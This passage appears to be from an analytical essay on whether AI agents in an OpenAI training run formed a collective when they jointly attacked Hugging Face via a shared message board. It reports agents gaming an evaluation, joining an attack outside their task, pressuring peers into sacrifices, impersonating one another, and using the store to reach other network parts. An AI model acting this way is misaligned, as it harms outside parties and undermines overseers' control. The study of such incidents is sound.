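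The most informative volunteers are therefore those with a good chance of passing, and many of the recruits had almost none. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. If an agent had seen an answer obtained by unintended means, the recruiters told it that it was already disqualified and had nothing to lose. One recruit that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such an agent thought it had little to lose by helping, though a purely self-interested agent would have had no reason to help.

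An agent called 49903 proposed one of these experiments, and others quickly tried it. But 49903 removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too great.

The absence of free-riding is stronger evidence of concern for the group. When a discovery benefits everyone, a self-interested agent does best to let others take the risks and do the work. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this. They saw a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in exchange for the same help, but agents usually shared what they had found without asking for anything in return.

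Not every agent took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. One agent judged another's actions against Hugging Face malicious and decided not to join. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, sometimes citing their peers' participation as a reason.

### Promises, holds and vetoes

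The agent KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose, that the result would help hundreds, and "please honor commit". KAM1196A's reasoning mentions fairness, and it decided to keep its word, but it is unclear whether it ran the experiment. "Please honor commit" is the kind of demand Gilbert describes, but because the other agent also appealed to the benefits, we can't tell whether the promise alone would have been enough.

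The agents also had conventions for managing work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a project or file. In one small team, only the owner was supposed to change one shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate had a copy but worried about breaking the rule. It looked up what another member had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked it, and held back its own changes. The team had a rule and a precedent for suspending it, and together these are close to the binding record that the claims office needed to have views of its own.

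Agents sometimes obeyed a veto even when it meant giving something up. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea.

But the agents had no rule for who could veto what or how long to wait for objections. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some agents ignored holds. One agent that had issued a hold found that someone had replaced its work, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and rushed to change it back. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

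Because the board did not verify names, anyone could post as anyone else. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action the other had not wanted. Agents then started adding cryptographic signatures to important messages, which let readers check that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

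### What survived a change of members

The founder gave the coordinator a file of its findings and unfinished projects, and the coordinator built on them. The projects continued after the agent that began them stopped leading, which is the kind of continuity Pettit looks for.

The attack itself had other leaders. On 11 July, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a promising discovery. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table had an assignment as a reason for joining, so most seem to have joined without being ordered to. Once the attack was under way, several agents took on the job of dividing it into "lanes" and assigning others to them.

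At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators think that some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents they had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. This collapse does not clearly show that the group could not survive without its coordinators, because many ordinary members disappeared too and the attack had produced little that was useful for the agents' purpose.

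It was not complete either. On 13 July a different agent was coordinating others, and work resumed on an earlier project. Later, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures the first wave had introduced. The conventions were still in use after most of the agents that devised them were gone, but a newcomer can learn a convention from old messages without joining the group that wrote them.

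### Training, and the reliability of the evidence

The agents' cooperation may have come partly from training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that the internal model's training was meant to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training to collaborate in certain cases might explain why agents accepted one another's assignments, but this question was outside the scope of their inquiry.

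The agents may also have learned to look for one another. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note in the same kind of store, asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The internal model was in training while agents could exchange these notes. OpenAI switched to a new store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, so if the habit carried over, it did so through training rather than through notes the agents could still read.

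This doesn't make the agents less of a collective, since soldiers also learn to act together in training, but it makes it harder to predict whether models with different training would do the same. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised", because agents collaborating through shared boards are an industry trend.

A more serious problem is that AI agents did much of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the transcripts and pick out examples. They warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the behaviour in the transcripts was. They saw no deliberate deception by these agents but could not rule it out. They also searched for team structures and large joint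 projects, but had no time to read much of the resulting analysis.

The data also have gaps. The investigators believe they had over 90% of the activity on the board, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and had found most of them by searching for agents that used the board. An agent that never encountered the board was unlikely to appear, so the transcripts can't show how typical the participants were. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning could be quoted, and many of the published passages are paraphrases.

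### Swarm, tribe or shared mistake

People often call the agents in the incident a "swarm", as in Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Cotra, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that they were a tribe. As he uses the word, a swarm's members react to their neighbours without a shared script, as flocking birds do. A tribe has norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that keep it going. Morris finds all of these in the logs, citing the holds and vetoes, the risky experiments and the signatures.

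Morris's description fits the small team with the shared file very well. It fits the rush to join the attack on 11 July less well, since most agents followed a promising lead, much as birds follow their neighbours. Morris also says that the behaviour emerged spontaneously and in the same steps as in human evolution. The agents' training makes it doubtful that the behaviour was spontaneous, and one sequence of events over five days, among models that had learned from human writing, is far too little evidence for the parallel with evolution. Morris sees the agents as managing their reputation as people do, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were nearly always trying to satisfy an automated scorer and rarely thought about human readers.

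A later Hungarian article, Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The judge who wasn't even there", November 2026), puts less weight on the group. It describes a chain of human design errors, overzealous models and a collective false belief instead of a conspiracy of machines, and gives the number of attackers as 688. The article draws mainly on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, so it offers a different interpretation but little new evidence. That interpretation is compatible with joint action, because people can jointly carry out a plan that rests on a mistake.

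### Which agents would each view count?

The groups that meet Bratman's conditions are small teams. The members of the team with the shared file knew who was responsible for what, adjusted to one another and covered for the absent owner. Another good candidate is a volunteer for one of the risky experiments and the half-dozen agents that helped it prepare. The 1,200 agents as a whole do not qualify, because many worked on unrelated projects and had no plans that needed to fit together.

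On Gilbert's account, the agents that made promises to each other were jointly committed, even if some promised under pressure. Tuomela and Bacharach would count the agents that reasoned from what was good for the group. The table lists 21 agents that wanted to help peers or return a favour, but this is only a rough estimate of how many reasoned this way. An agent can return a favour without reasoning this way, and some agents may have reasoned this way without saying so.

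By List and Pettit's criteria, the best candidate for a collective agent is probably the coordinator's network on 9 and 10 July, which had goals, records, a division of labour and the means to act. If the coordinator made all the important decisions, the network was closer to one agent with many helpers. But the recipients also delegated work, and some bargained over what they would do. The board as a whole had no procedure for combining the views of 1,200 agents into a single view, since a veto could block an action but not establish a group view.

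On the fourth view, the collective agent could include nearly every agent on the board between 9 and 11 July. A single agent trying to learn how to pass the evaluation would also have explored several approaches, moved most of its effort to the best lead, and lost interest when nothing useful turned up. But it would not have overwritten its own work or invented mailboxes twice. Several hundred separate agents with similar aims would also have followed the same lead, so the record does not show that the one-agent model predicts better than a model of separate agents. Testing which predicts better would require rerunning the agents with different incentives, but OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and closed it to researchers.

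On the fifth view, the relevant set is every agent that could reach the shared store, including those that never posted. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On the fifth view, they already had grounds to stop it that day, whether or not any of the agents thought of themselves as a collective.
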